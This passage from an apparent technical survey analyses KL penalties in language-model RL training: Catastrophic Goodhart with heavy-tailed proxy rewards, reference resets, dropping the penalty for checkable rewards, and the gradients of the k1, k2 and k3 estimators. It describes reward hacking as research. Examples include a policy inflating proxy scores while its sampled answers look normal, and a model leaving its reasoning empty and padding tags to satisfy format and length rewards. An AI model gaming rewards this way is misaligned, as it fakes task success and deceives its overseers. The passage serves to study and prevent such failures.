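So far, a small enough KL has kept the damage small, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail. The paper treats the proxy reward as the true value of a response plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL. If the true value is light-tailed, a small KL also keeps its average close to the reference model's, so the proxy reward can grow without limit while the answers barely improve.

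The proof raises the probability of errors above a threshold t to c/t, where c is a constant, and leaves the relative probabilities within each side of the threshold unchanged. In an example where c = 10 and all responses have the same true value, the reference model produces an error above t with probability 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in the light-tailed case.

| Threshold t | Policy's chance of an error above t | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
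|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.151 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 9.99 |

The expected proxy reward rises by about 15 in every heavy-tailed case and by about 10 in every light-tailed one. With the heavy tail, the log-ratio of an extreme response grows only like the logarithm of t, while the policy produces such responses 10/t of the time, so the KL shrinks toward zero as t grows. With the light tail, the log-ratio grows like t itself, which cancels the falling frequency and keeps the KL from shrinking toward zero. The target view also fails in the heavy-tailed case, because the normalizing constant Z is infinite for every β and π* therefore does not exist.

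Such a policy would also be hard to detect. The blog post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* points out that the policy matches the reference model almost all the time, so a sample of its answers might look normal.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, mostly appeared light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL of about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in reward. The search was not exhaustive, but it gives little reason to expect this failure from ordinary reward models. The failure is more plausible with rewards such as an agent's financial returns, or scores from a judge that can output any number. The theorem also shows only that bad policies with high scores exist, and training might not find them.

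Light-tailed errors are not enough for safety, however. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true value keeps growing as β falls if it is unbounded and the errors are both light-tailed and independent of it. Gao's gold rewards fell, so at least one of these conditions probably failed there, and Kwa and colleagues suspect it was independence. Suppose a proxy scores excellent and terrible answers accurately but makes large random errors on middling ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, but under strong enough selection the highest scores go to middling answers with large errors in their favor.

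A bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows that if the proxy's error stays within an interval of width M, the average gap between proxy and true reward can change by at most M · √(KL/2). At a KL of 0.02 nats, that limit is a tenth of M. From 2 nats upward the bound is useless, because the average error can never change by more than M anyway. Ziegler and colleagues used a target of 8 nats, well above that threshold.

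Another option is to replace the KL with a divergence that is more sensitive to rare, extreme changes. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Rényi divergence, which at order 2 is the logarithm of the average of π/π_ref over the policy's responses. In the heavy-tailed example, it rises from 9.2 to 11.5 to 13.8 as t increases, whereas the KL vanishes. In the paper's experiments with heavy-tailed rewards and attacks on the reward through particular tokens, Rényi penalties kept proxy and gold rewards in better agreement than KL penalties did. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) objects to relying on distance at all, because a policy confined to a smaller region around the reference model still maximizes the wrong reward. It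 argues that correcting the reward is more direct.

### Whether a reset is only a weaker brake

If only the policy's distance from its starting point mattered, the path it took to reach that distance would make no difference. Reference resets can test this. Training for k rounds with penalty coefficient β, and resetting the reference to the current policy between rounds, has the same optimum as training for one round with coefficient β/k. On this view, resets should therefore do no more than a weaker penalty would.

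*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares a fixed reference with periodic resets on Reddit summaries, using an 8-billion-parameter gold model. One run of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model used β = 0.06 and a fixed reference. Another used β = 0.3 and reset the reference every 200 steps, so the optima should match after five rounds. At around step 1,200 the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. Resets also gave more gold reward at a given KL from the initial model than any fixed β the researchers tried, so gold reward in this setting did not depend on KL alone.

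The researchers also kept the original reference and lowered β to β/i in round i, which gives the same optimum as resetting the reference after each round. This worked better than a fixed β but not as well as resets.

The benefit of resets varied with the model and the task. On the summaries, resets raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and from 54.1% to 70.2% for the smallest Qwen model. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the win rate was 82.5% without resets and 82.0% with them. On AlpacaFarm, resets were slightly better than a fixed reference at the smallest model size and worse at the other two.

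The proposed explanation is that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks in the proxy reward, where a small change to the policy loses much of the score. In each round between resets, the gradient grew at first and then shrank once the reward had levelled off. The proxy's errors on the policy's current responses also shrank. The next round therefore started in a region where the proxy was more accurate, and the new reference kept the policy near that region. If β is lowered instead, the penalty still pulls the policy toward the original model.

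To test this idea, the researchers dropped the KL penalty and penalized the squared size of the gradient instead. The AlpacaFarm win rates were 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2%, all higher than with a KL penalty. This suggests that preventing reward hacking does not require penalizing distance from a reference. The theoretical argument is less secure, since it assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly. A proxy could also be wrong over a broad, flat region, where the gradient would be small despite the error.

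A reference that moves without sudden resets can also help. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) uses a target between the initial and current policies, and on three datasets it got a better trade-off between reward and KL than methods with a fixed reference.

Resets may be useful even when the reward is perfect. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a problem in which the initial model gives the best response at least one time in six. Ordinary gradient ascent still makes that response exponentially rare before it recovers, even though expected reward rises throughout. This can happen because a common, fairly good response can gain probability faster than a rarer, better one. A fixed KL penalty does not prevent this. It has to be weak to allow a nearly optimal policy, and a weak penalty counteracts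 the decline only after the best response has almost disappeared.

With resets, each round can use a strong penalty that keeps the policy close to its latest reference, and the rounds together can still reach the optimum. Huang and colleagues prove this for simplified versions of PPO and GRPO. Training with a single weak penalty can have the same final optimum but take exponentially longer to reach it. But their theory assumes that training optimizes the true reward, so it does not explain why resets improved the gold reward in the Pythia runs when the proxy rewards were similar.

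## Whether training on checkable answers needs the penalty

Most of the damage described in the previous section came from optimizing a flawed reward model. In mathematics and programming, software can often check the answer, so much of that danger seems to disappear. In March 2025, three groups released recipes for training reasoning models without the KL penalty. Many developers followed them, but some large models are still trained with the penalty, and several groups report that their training collapsed without it.

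### The case for dropping it

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the argument about rewards. In RLHF, the penalty keeps the policy among responses that the reward model can score reliably. A rule that compares the final answer with the correct one works equally well on any response, so the penalty isn't needed for this purpose, and Liu and colleagues set β to zero in all their work.

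*DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives a different reason for dropping the KL penalty. It argues that RLHF is supposed to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far, but a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning can end up far from where it started, so the restriction is unnecessary.

At β = 0.04, the coefficient in DeepSeekMath, a divergence of 25 nats cancels a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Over a response of 10,000 tokens, that is 0.0025 nats per token, which leaves little room for a new style of writing. But if the reference model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, the policy can remove the wrong answers with a divergence of only 4.6 nats, however long the responses are. So reasoning models, which do move far from their starting point, may not need to move that far to answer correctly.

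The remaining argument for dropping the penalty is that it saves memory and computation. A frozen copy of a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and it has to process every sampled token. Generating the responses usually takes longer than this processing, so the saving in total training time is smaller than the saving in memory. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, add that removing the penalty leaves less code to maintain and one fewer setting to tune.

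The argument about rewards is the most important of these, and it holds only if the answer check is the whole reward. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes a model that learned to leave its reasoning section empty and give only an answer, which satisfied the format check. When the researchers added a reward for length, the model earned it in some responses by adding more empty tags. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by rewarding only correct answers, not format.

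### What the removal experiments compared

The early ablations, experiments that add or remove one component at a time, support the case less well than its popularity suggests. *DAPO* reports 50% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, after training the base model Qwen2.5-32B. Plain GRPO reached 30%. Five changes, added one after another, make up the difference:

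- Ignoring truncated responses in the loss raised the score to 36%.
- A higher upper clipping limit raised it to 38%.
- A gradual penalty for overlong responses raised it to 41%.
- Giving every token in the batch equal weight raised it to 42%.
- Replacing prompts on which all sampled responses were right, or all were wrong, raised it to 50%.

Removing the KL penalty is not one of the five, so the 20-point gain gives no estimate of its effect.

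Liu and colleagues reached 43.3% on the same exam with a 7-billion-parameter model, after 27 hours of training on eight GPUs. They also trained without the penalty, but did not test how removing it affected the score. They cite Hu and colleagues, who did run a comparison, for the suggestion that removing it may improve results.

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO and compared putting the penalty in the loss, putting it in the reward, and leaving it out. The version without a penalty had the best average score on two mathematics benchmarks and a set of graduate-level science questions, and its responses grew the most in length. In a separate experiment with a Llama 3.1 model that had already been trained on written-out reasoning, the best results again came without a KL loss. This is direct evidence that the penalty can slow learning at the coefficients they tried, but a coefficient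 a hundred times smaller may do no harm.

Hu and colleagues' training also needed a stabilizer less than most. They used each batch of responses for only one policy update, so the current policy and π_old were the same when the update began, the PPO ratio was 1, and clipping never took effect. A 32-billion-parameter model trained stably this way without a KL penalty and scored 48.1% on the 2024 AIME. By contrast, *DAPO* used 16 updates per batch and relied on clipping. Hu and colleagues show convincingly that training on fresh samples can work without the penalty, but their result is weaker evidence about training on older samples, where stability is harder to maintain.

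### Small penalties against collapse

*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, by contrast, reports that training easily collapsed without the penalty and that a coefficient of 0.0001 prevented this. The researchers suspect that something about visual-spatial tasks was responsible. Zhang and Ba also found that they needed a small positive β to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's weights rather than only a small set of added weights. They point out in support that large training runs still use the penalty, but other large runs work without it.

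The target view can't explain why such a small coefficient would matter. At β = 0.0001, the limit on the optimum's distance from the reference model is 10,000 nats, which permits almost any policy. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) does find a difference between a vanishingly small penalty and none, in an idealized model where the policy picks a strategy and then an answer. With no penalty, the policy collapses onto the valid strategies that were most probable at the start, which reduces the variety of working strategies but doesn't break training. A small penalty also acts slowly. Once all the remaining strategies are equally good, only the penalty moves the policy, so the time it needs to take effect grows like 1/β.

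A small penalty more plausibly slows the model's drift from the reference model. GRPO's advantages are typically around 1 in magnitude, so on an ordinary token a coefficient of 0.0001 gives the penalty roughly a ten-thousandth of the reward's weight. But the advantages within a group sum to zero, so their effects partly cancel, while the penalty on average keeps pulling toward the reference model. This pull could add up over thousands of steps, but whether it would be enough to prevent a collapse is an open question.

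A larger KL penalty does not necessarily make training more stable. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares coefficients of 0.001 and 0.04. With the larger one, responses suddenly became very long and often nonsensical for about 200 steps before returning to normal. Accuracy was also lower, at 53.9% against 56.3% for classifying images and 63.6% against 65.8% for answering questions about them. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a possible cause. When a sampled token has become much less likely under the policy than under the reference model, the gradient of the k3 penalty in GRPO's loss raises the token's probability with a weight that has no upper limit. This makes the updates noisy and can destabilize training. Whether a penalty stabilizes training may therefore depend on which formula the code differentiates.

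A stronger penalty did help in *Where to Look* (2026), where models explored a scene to reach a target viewpoint. Before reinforcement learning, the model succeeded 24.8% of the time. Single-turn GRPO lowered this to 15.0% at β = 0.05 and to 9.4% at β = 0.01. The stronger penalty limited the damage, but the model would have done better with no reinforcement learning. The penalty slows the model's movement away from its starting point, so it helps when training makes the model worse, which can evidently happen even with a checkable reward.

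*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discounts the reward for each token of reasoning to get shorter answers. If the policy changes too quickly under this pressure, it can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. The method adds a KL penalty, with periodic reference resets, to slow the change.

Elsewhere, removing the penalty causes no obvious harm. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) reports large gains in machine translation quality without it, many of which came before responses grew much longer.

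### Prolonged training with resets

NVIDIA tested the penalty in much longer training in its work on prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL). In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) started from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They trained it on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. They added the penalty to the loss using the k3 estimator, with β = 0.0001. They also used DAPO's looser upper clipping limit and its filtering of prompts, and made four updates on each batch. Training took about 16,000 GPU hours.

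Training consisted of eight successive runs, with occasional hard resets. A hard reset is a reference reset that also clears the optimizer's state, which is the running averages of past gradients that determine the size of each step. The researchers reset when validation scores fell or stopped improving.

The first run improved for a while and then became unstable. When the researchers simply continued it, scores on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. The second run began with a hard reset and otherwise used the same settings, and validation scores rose again. The third run added instruction-following problems. It ended when responses suddenly grew longer because the model repeated its answers and failed to stop.

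Later runs changed more than the reference. Runs 4 and 5 penalized responses that did not end properly. Runs 6 and 7 included two more hard resets and doubled the number of responses per prompt to 32. Run 8 doubled the length limit to 16,000 tokens and went back to 16 responses per prompt. By the end, average scores had risen by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the original model often put its answer in the wrong kind of tag, even on easy puzzles.

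These results support resets more clearly than they support the penalty. The penalty was already active when the first run deteriorated, so it was not enough to keep training stable. Sampling temperature also mattered. In an early-stage test, a temperature of 0.6 led to instability, while 1.2, which makes the samples more varied, gave steady improvement. NVIDIA explains the resets by saying that the KL term can come to dominate the loss as training proceeds, so that the policy barely changes. DAPO similarly argues that a fixed reference holds the policy back.

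The resets also replaced the reference model and cleared the optimizer's state at the same time, so clearing the optimizer's state alone might have rescued the first run. One test could reset only one of the two. Another could drop the penalty for the whole schedule and reset only the optimizer. *Scaling Up RL* compares β = 0 with β = 0.0001, but the comparison covers the loss of entropy early in training, not whether training can continue through eight runs.

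The best interval between resets is also uncertain. In RLHF, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found that more steps between resets gave a better trade-off between gold reward and KL. The best interval could differ with a checked reward, because the resets are then meant to let the policy keep learning rather than to keep it where a reward model is accurate.

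NVIDIA's explanation for why other groups did well without the penalty is that they mostly started from base models, which have to change a great deal before they reason well, whereas a model that already reasons has more to lose from drifting. This is reasonable, but there are counterexamples. The Llama model that Hu and colleagues used had already learned from written-out reasoning, and it did best without the penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a fully open model, also leaves the penalty out, even though its reasoning model had gone through supervised and preference training before reinforcement learning.

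### A reference that trails the policy

Zhang and Ba avoid sudden resets by using a moving average as the reference. They recommend updating it every ten training steps and keeping a fraction η = 0.99 of the old reference weights each time. The initial model's weights still make up 61% of the average after 500 steps and 13% after 2,000.

Their stability analysis follows the lag δ, the difference between the policy's weights and the reference's. Close to the reference model, the KL divergence is approximately ½ δᵀFδ. Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to small changes in its weights. Zhang and Ba assume that F and the reward gradient g stay roughly constant for a while and that the reference updates at every step. In a direction where F has eigenvalue λ, the lag then follows

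δ_next = (η − αβλ) · δ + αg

where α is the learning rate. The lag settles down if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1. Since λ is never negative and η is below 1, only the lower limit can fail, so the condition is

αβλ_max < 1 + η

with λ_max the largest eigenvalue of F. If αβλ_max is between η and 1 + η, the lag still settles, but it swings back and forth first. Above 1 + η, the penalty pulls so hard that each correction overshoots by more than the last.

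The condition sets an upper limit on the penalty but no lower limit. It holds at β = 0, so it does not explain why training would collapse without a penalty. With the learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and the β of 0.001 that Zhang and Ba mostly used, the condition fails only if λ_max reaches about 2 billion. This figure is rough because the analysis assumes plain gradient steps, while the experiments used the Adam optimizer, which rescales them.

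The experiments show that the choice of reference matters. On six mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 43.0% before training, 50.3% after ordinary GRPO and 52.8% with the new method. Zhang and Ba credit this gain to the moving reference. In another task, a 3-billion-parameter base model learned to answer questions with a search engine. Over seven datasets, it averaged 31.2% after GRPO with a fixed reference and 34.8% with the moving reference.

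Zhang and Ba also changed how the code computed the penalty. Instead of using only the sampled token, they computed the KL exactly over the most probable tokens and added an estimate for the rest. The average score on the search task rose to 36.4% with reverse KL and to 42.3% with forward KL, although the forward run also used half the learning rate. These results count against treating small coefficients as equivalent to zero, because the formula would hardly matter if a penalty with β = 0.001 had little influence on training.

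The baseline in these comparisons is GRPO with a fixed reference, so they do not show that the penalty is better than no penalty. A moving reference weakens the pull toward the initial model, and its advantage could mean either that a nearby reference is useful or that the fixed one was limiting improvement. A matched run at β = 0 would help distinguish these explanations.

### What current recipes do

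Open training recipes from 2025 and 2026 differ on whether to keep the penalty. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs, adopts DAPO's changes, including the removal of the penalty. *Olmo 3* calls the removal common practice, citing DAPO and GLM-4.5, and reports that it caused neither overoptimization nor instability. However, Kimi K2 kept the penalty.

DeepSeek still uses the KL penalty selectively. *DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects the k3 formula for samples that come from an older policy and varies the strength of the penalty by domain. It reports that a weak penalty, or none, could improve performance in mathematics. The same training run includes general tasks, where another model scores responses against a list of criteria. A stronger penalty would make sense where the score is easier to fool, but the finding comes from practical experience with a full training recipe, so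 it doesn't show that the kind of reward is why a weaker penalty can help in mathematics.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training specialist models for separate domains with GRPO, at settings close to those in DeepSeek's earlier work. On-policy distillation then combines the domains, replacing the reinforcement learning stage that used to do so. In this method, a model writes its own responses and learns to match a teacher's token probabilities on them, usually by minimizing reverse KL to the teacher. The main objective is then much like the KL penalty, except that it pulls the model toward a teacher worth imitating instead of the old reference model.

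| Recipe | Model at the start of reinforcement learning | Penalty | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Base model for R1-Zero, fine-tuned model for R1 | k3 in loss | Periodic resets |
| *DAPO* | Base model | None | None |
| Hu and colleagues | Base model | None | None |
| *Scaling Up RL* | Model trained on R1's responses | k3 in loss, β = 0.0001 | Hard resets when progress fails |
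| *Olmo 3* | Model after supervised and preference training | None | None |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Model trained on specialists' responses | Corrected k3 in loss, weak or absent for mathematics | Separate reference model |
| Zhang and Ba | Base model for search, reasoning model for mathematics | Exact KL over the top tokens in loss, β = 0.001 | Moving average of the policy |

The table includes strong reasoning models trained with and without the penalty, so training on checkable answers does not always need it. The comparison is weak evidence about whether the penalty helps, because the recipes also differ in their data, clipping, learning rates and number of updates per batch. Citations add little independent evidence, since several papers cite earlier recipes to justify removing the penalty.

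Few studies directly compare a zero coefficient with a positive one, and their results disagree. Removing the penalty improved results for Hu and colleagues, caused a collapse in the visual-spatial experiments, and did not prevent large gains in translation. On this evidence, the penalty is an optional stabilizer for training on checkable answers, and its value depends on what else in the training setup keeps the policy stable.

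### The comparison that would decide it

A decisive experiment would train both a base model and a model that already reasons, each with β at 0, 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, using the same data, clipping and learning rate. The runs would have to be long, since the first ProRL run showed no obvious problems until near its end. It would compare the runs at equal compute rather than equal numbers of steps, because each step takes less compute without the penalty.

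The effect of resets needs a separate test. With β = 0.0001, one group of runs would reset only the reference model, another only the optimizer, a third both and a fourth neither. With β = 0 there is no reference model to reset, so those runs would reset only the optimizer. If they lasted as long and scored as well as runs with the full ProRL recipe, the penalty would be unnecessary in that setting. If they collapsed while the runs with β = 0.0001 remained stable, the case for a stabilizer would be much stronger.

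Each setting would also need many random seeds. If a recipe collapses one time in five, three runs will all succeed about half the time, and ten will all succeed 11% of the time. A single run without the penalty is therefore weak evidence that the recipe is safe if it stays stable, or that the missing penalty was the cause if it collapses. Repeating the experiment with one update per batch and again with sixteen would show whether the penalty still helps when the samples are fresh.

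## The gradient each estimator produces

Two training runs with the same β can apply different penalties, because the gradient depends on which estimator the code uses and on whether the estimate goes in the reward or the loss. One combination applies no penalty on average, and another can push the policy away from the reference model. The algebra is simplest for the choice of a single token after a fixed text.

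### Three estimates of one number

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, set out the three formulas. For a token a that the policy has sampled, they are:

k1 = log [π(a)/π_ref(a)]

k2 = ½ · (log [π(a)/π_ref(a)])²

k3 = log [π(a)/π_ref(a)] + π_ref(a)/π(a) − 1

Reverse KL is defined as the average of k1 over the policy's samples, so k1 is unbiased, but individual values can be negative. When the two distributions are close, positive and negative values nearly cancel, and the small remainder is hard to measure.

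Squaring the log-ratio removes the cancellation, because every sample then gives a positive measure of how far apart the two models are. The average of k2 only approximates the KL. Schulman explains that many measures of distance between distributions average some function of the ratio π_ref/π, and that two such measures agree to second order for nearby distributions if their functions have the same curvature at a ratio of 1. The functions for k2 and the KL both have curvature 1 there.

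k3 keeps the correct average and reduces the noise with a control variate, a quantity that averages zero and tends to be high when the estimate is low. The ratio π_ref/π has an average of exactly 1 under the policy, because multiplying it by π(a) and summing over all tokens gives the sum of π_ref. So π_ref/π − 1 averages zero, and adding any multiple λ of it to k1 leaves the average unchanged. The λ that minimizes the variance depends on both distributions and is hard to calculate. Schulman chose λ = 1, which guarantees that the estimate is never negative, because log x is never greater than x − 1.

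Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, X, Y and Z. Training has doubled X's probability, cut Y's to a quarter of its original value and slightly raised Z's.

| Token | π | π_ref | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.240 | 0.193 |
| Y | 0.1 | 0.4 | −1.386 | 0.961 | 1.614 |
| Z | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.134 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Average under π | | | 0.261 | 0.220 | 0.261 |
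| Standard deviation | | | 0.609 | 0.270 | 0.459 |

The true KL is 0.261 nats. k1 and k3 equal it on average, while k2 averages 16% too low. k3 varies less than k1, but its λ = 1 is far from the best choice here. With λ = 0.578, the standard deviation would be 0.164.

The advantage of k3 over k1 is much greater when the distributions are closer. Schulman tested two normal distributions with a KL of 0.005. The standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true KL, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the KL would take 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. At a KL of 0.5, the standard deviation was 2 times the true KL for k1 and 1.7 times for k3, and k2 was 25% too high. Schulman concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better than k2.

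Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that this does not hold in general, because k3 can be severely biased or have infinite variance. If the reference model gives probability 0.4 to a token the policy never produces, the ratio averages 0.6 instead of 1, and k3 is on average 0.4 too low. For two normal distributions with the same mean, the variance of k3 is infinite if the reference's variance is at least twice the policy's.

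All of this concerns how well the formulas measure a KL divergence. Schulman was writing about cases where the KL is often just a diagnostic, and his post does not discuss gradients.

### Why a good estimate can have the wrong gradient

The average of any quantity f over the policy's samples is the sum of π(a) · f(a) over all tokens. A change in the model's weights can affect this sum by changing f(a), and it can also change π(a), which determines how often each token comes up. The product rule gives one term for each effect. Since ∇π = π · ∇log π, the result is

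∇E[f] = E[f · ∇log π] + E[∇f]

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, call E[f · ∇log π] the score-function part and E[∇f] the path-wise part. A correct gradient generally needs both.

Each of the usual placements supplies only one of the two parts of the gradient. An estimate in the reward is a plain number that multiplies ∇log π, as the reward does, so it supplies the score-function part. An estimate in the loss supplies the path-wise part, because the software differentiates the formula with the sampled tokens held fixed and leaves out the effect of the weights on which tokens are sampled.

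This problem does not arise if the code sums over the whole vocabulary, because the probabilities π(a) then appear in the formula and the software differentiates them too. With sampling, the probabilities are not in the formula and affect only how often each token is drawn.

The correct gradient of reverse KL follows from setting f = k1. The reference model is fixed, so ∇k1 is just ∇log π. Its average is zero, because the average of ∇log π is the sum of ∇π over all tokens, and the probabilities always sum to one. Only the score-function part remains:

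∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π]

### The placements compared

Every placement multiplies ∇log π for the sampled token by some number. Training descends this gradient, so a positive multiplier lowers the sampled token's probability and a negative one raises it. The last three columns of the table show the average change in each token's score after one step in the example, with a learning rate and β of 1. This assumes that each token has its own adjustable score and that a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

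| Placement | Multiplier | Average gradient | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in loss | 1 | Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k1 in reward | log(π/π_ref) | Reverse KL | −0.216 | +0.165 | +0.051 |
| k2 in loss | log(π/π_ref) | Reverse KL | −0.216 | +0.165 | +0.051 |
| k2 in reward | k2 | Neither KL | −0.010 | −0.074 | +0.084 |
| k3 in loss | 1 − π_ref/π | Forward KL | −0.250 | +0.300 | −0.050 |
| k3 in reward | k3 | Reverse KL minus forward KL | +0.034 | −0.135 | +0.101 |

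With k1 in the loss, the penalty's gradient doesn't depend on the reference model. It pushes down the log-probability of every sampled token equally, whether the policy makes that token more or less likely than the reference model does. These pushes cancel on average, so the penalty only adds noise. Liu and colleagues point out that this is the reverse of subtracting a baseline, the standard way to reduce variance in policy gradients. A developer who logs k1 would still see an accurate estimate of the KL, even though the penalty does nothing to limit it.

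With k1 in the reward, the multiplier is the log-ratio, so the average gradient is exactly that of reverse KL. PPO-style training has used this placement from the start. k2 in the loss gives the same gradient, because the derivative of half the squared log-ratio is the log-ratio times its own derivative. Zhang and Ba note that k2 has the wrong value but the correct reverse KL gradient. The value is wrong because the average of k2 is not the KL. The gradient is still correct because differentiating k2 in the loss leaves out one of the two terms in the gradient of that average, and the remaining term is the gradient of the KL.

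The gradients from k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss match exactly for each sampled token, but a training algorithm can still treat the two penalties differently. Many algorithms standardize the reward after subtracting the penalty, which rescales the penalty too, while a term in the loss keeps its original size. In the earlier group with one correct response in four, where the standard deviation was 0.433, standardizing makes a small penalty in the reward about 2.3 times as strong as the same penalty in the loss. A token's penalty in the reward can also affect the credit that earlier tokens in the response receive.

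When k3 is in the loss, its log-ratio term contributes nothing to the gradient on average, as with k1. The average gradient comes from the control variate, whose derivative is −(π_ref/π) · ∇log π. Averaging this over the policy's samples is the same as averaging −∇log π over the reference model's, which gives the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π). The average change to each token's score is π_ref − π.

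The two divergences can push a token's score in opposite directions, as they do for token Z. The policy gives Z slightly more probability than the reference model does, so forward KL lowers its score. Reverse KL raises Z's score because its log-ratio of 0.134 is below the average of 0.261. Part of the probability that X loses goes to Z.

k3 in the reward is the most harmful placement in the example. It raises the score of X, which the policy has already doubled, and lowers the score of Y, which has already fallen to a quarter. A small step in this direction increases the KL. The reason is that k3 is never negative, so subtracting it from the reward penalizes every sampled token, and the largest penalty, 1.614, falls on Y. The policy can avoid that penalty by producing Y even less often. k2 in the reward has the same defect. Near the reference model, reverse and forward KL have almost the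 same gradient, so their difference almost vanishes, and k3 in the reward starts out with hardly any pull back toward the reference.

Shah and colleagues checked these results on a small model of binary sequences for which they could compute the exact gradient. They compared k1 and k3 in both placements, over 200 trials of 1,000 sequences each. Only k1 in the reward gave a gradient with little bias, and k3 in the reward gave the most biased gradient.

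They also note that putting an estimate in both the reward and the loss restores the full gradient. For k3 this works token by token, because its two multipliers add up to the log-ratio. For Y they are 1.614 and −3, which sum to −1.386. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* describes another fix, called k3+, which logs the value of k3 as a low-noise KL estimate but differentiates k2 to get a reverse KL gradient for the update.

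Tang and Munos swap the names of the two divergences, calling KL(π_ref‖π) "reverse". *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) follows their naming when it states that k3 yields a reverse KL gradient, but the formula is the same.

### How hard each penalty pulls

GRPO puts k3 in the loss, so its penalty multiplies ∇log π by 1 − π_ref/π instead of log(π/π_ref). For X, where π is twice π_ref, these multipliers are 0.5 and 0.69. For Y, where π is a quarter of π_ref, they are −3 and −1.39. The difference between the multipliers grows as the policy moves further from the reference model.

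| π/π_ref | Reverse KL: log(π/π_ref) | k3 in loss: 1 − π_ref/π |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | −4.61 | −99 |
| 1/4 (token Y) | −1.39 | −3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (token X) | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.99 |

When the policy has raised a token's probability, π_ref/π lies between 0 and 1, so k3's multiplier cannot exceed 1. When the policy has lowered it, π_ref/π has no upper limit, so the multiplier's magnitude has none either. The logarithm has no limit in either direction but grows slowly. Liu and colleagues describe k3 in the loss as a first-order approximation to the reverse KL penalty, since log x is close to x − 1 when x is near 1. If the policy has raised a token's probability by 5%, k3's multiplier is 0.048 and the logarithm is 0.049.

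The cap limits how much the penalty can counteract a strong reward. At β = 0.04, k3 in the loss can subtract at most 0.04 from the advantage of a token whose probability has risen above the reference model's, however far the policy has moved. The reverse KL penalty exceeds 0.04 once the token is more than e times as likely as under the reference model, and it keeps growing with the log-ratio. Even so, the log-ratio would have to reach 25 to offset an advantage of 1. Liu and colleagues expect k3's weaker constraint to matter most late in training, when the policy has raised the probability of many of the tokens it samples.

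For a token that the policy has made rare, the average pull depends on both the size of the multiplier and how often the token is sampled. Suppose the probability of Y falls to 0.001. k3's multiplier is then −399, but Y comes up only once in a thousand samples, so its average contribution is −0.399. The log-ratio is −5.99 and contributes only −0.006. On average, k3 in the loss therefore protects rare tokens far more strongly than a reverse KL penalty does, but it does so through occasional, very large updates. A batch in which Y never appears has no direct pull on Y.

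*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes this noise. The variance of k3's multiplier is the chi-square divergence between the reference model and the policy, which is the sum of (π_ref − π)²/π over all tokens. In the original example it is 1.03. When the policy gives Y a probability of 0.001, Y contributes about 159 to the variance but only 0.036 to the mean square of the log-ratio. If stability matters most, Liu and colleagues suggest a penalty with a bounded multiplier. One such penalty is a squared error like the one for the language model MiniMax-01, which keeps the multiplier between −1 and 1.

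### Where forward KL leads

Without a reward, both penalties lead to the same place, because each divergence is zero only when the policy equals the reference model. With a reward, they define different targets. The objective with forward KL is

maximize E[r] − β · KL(π_ref‖π)

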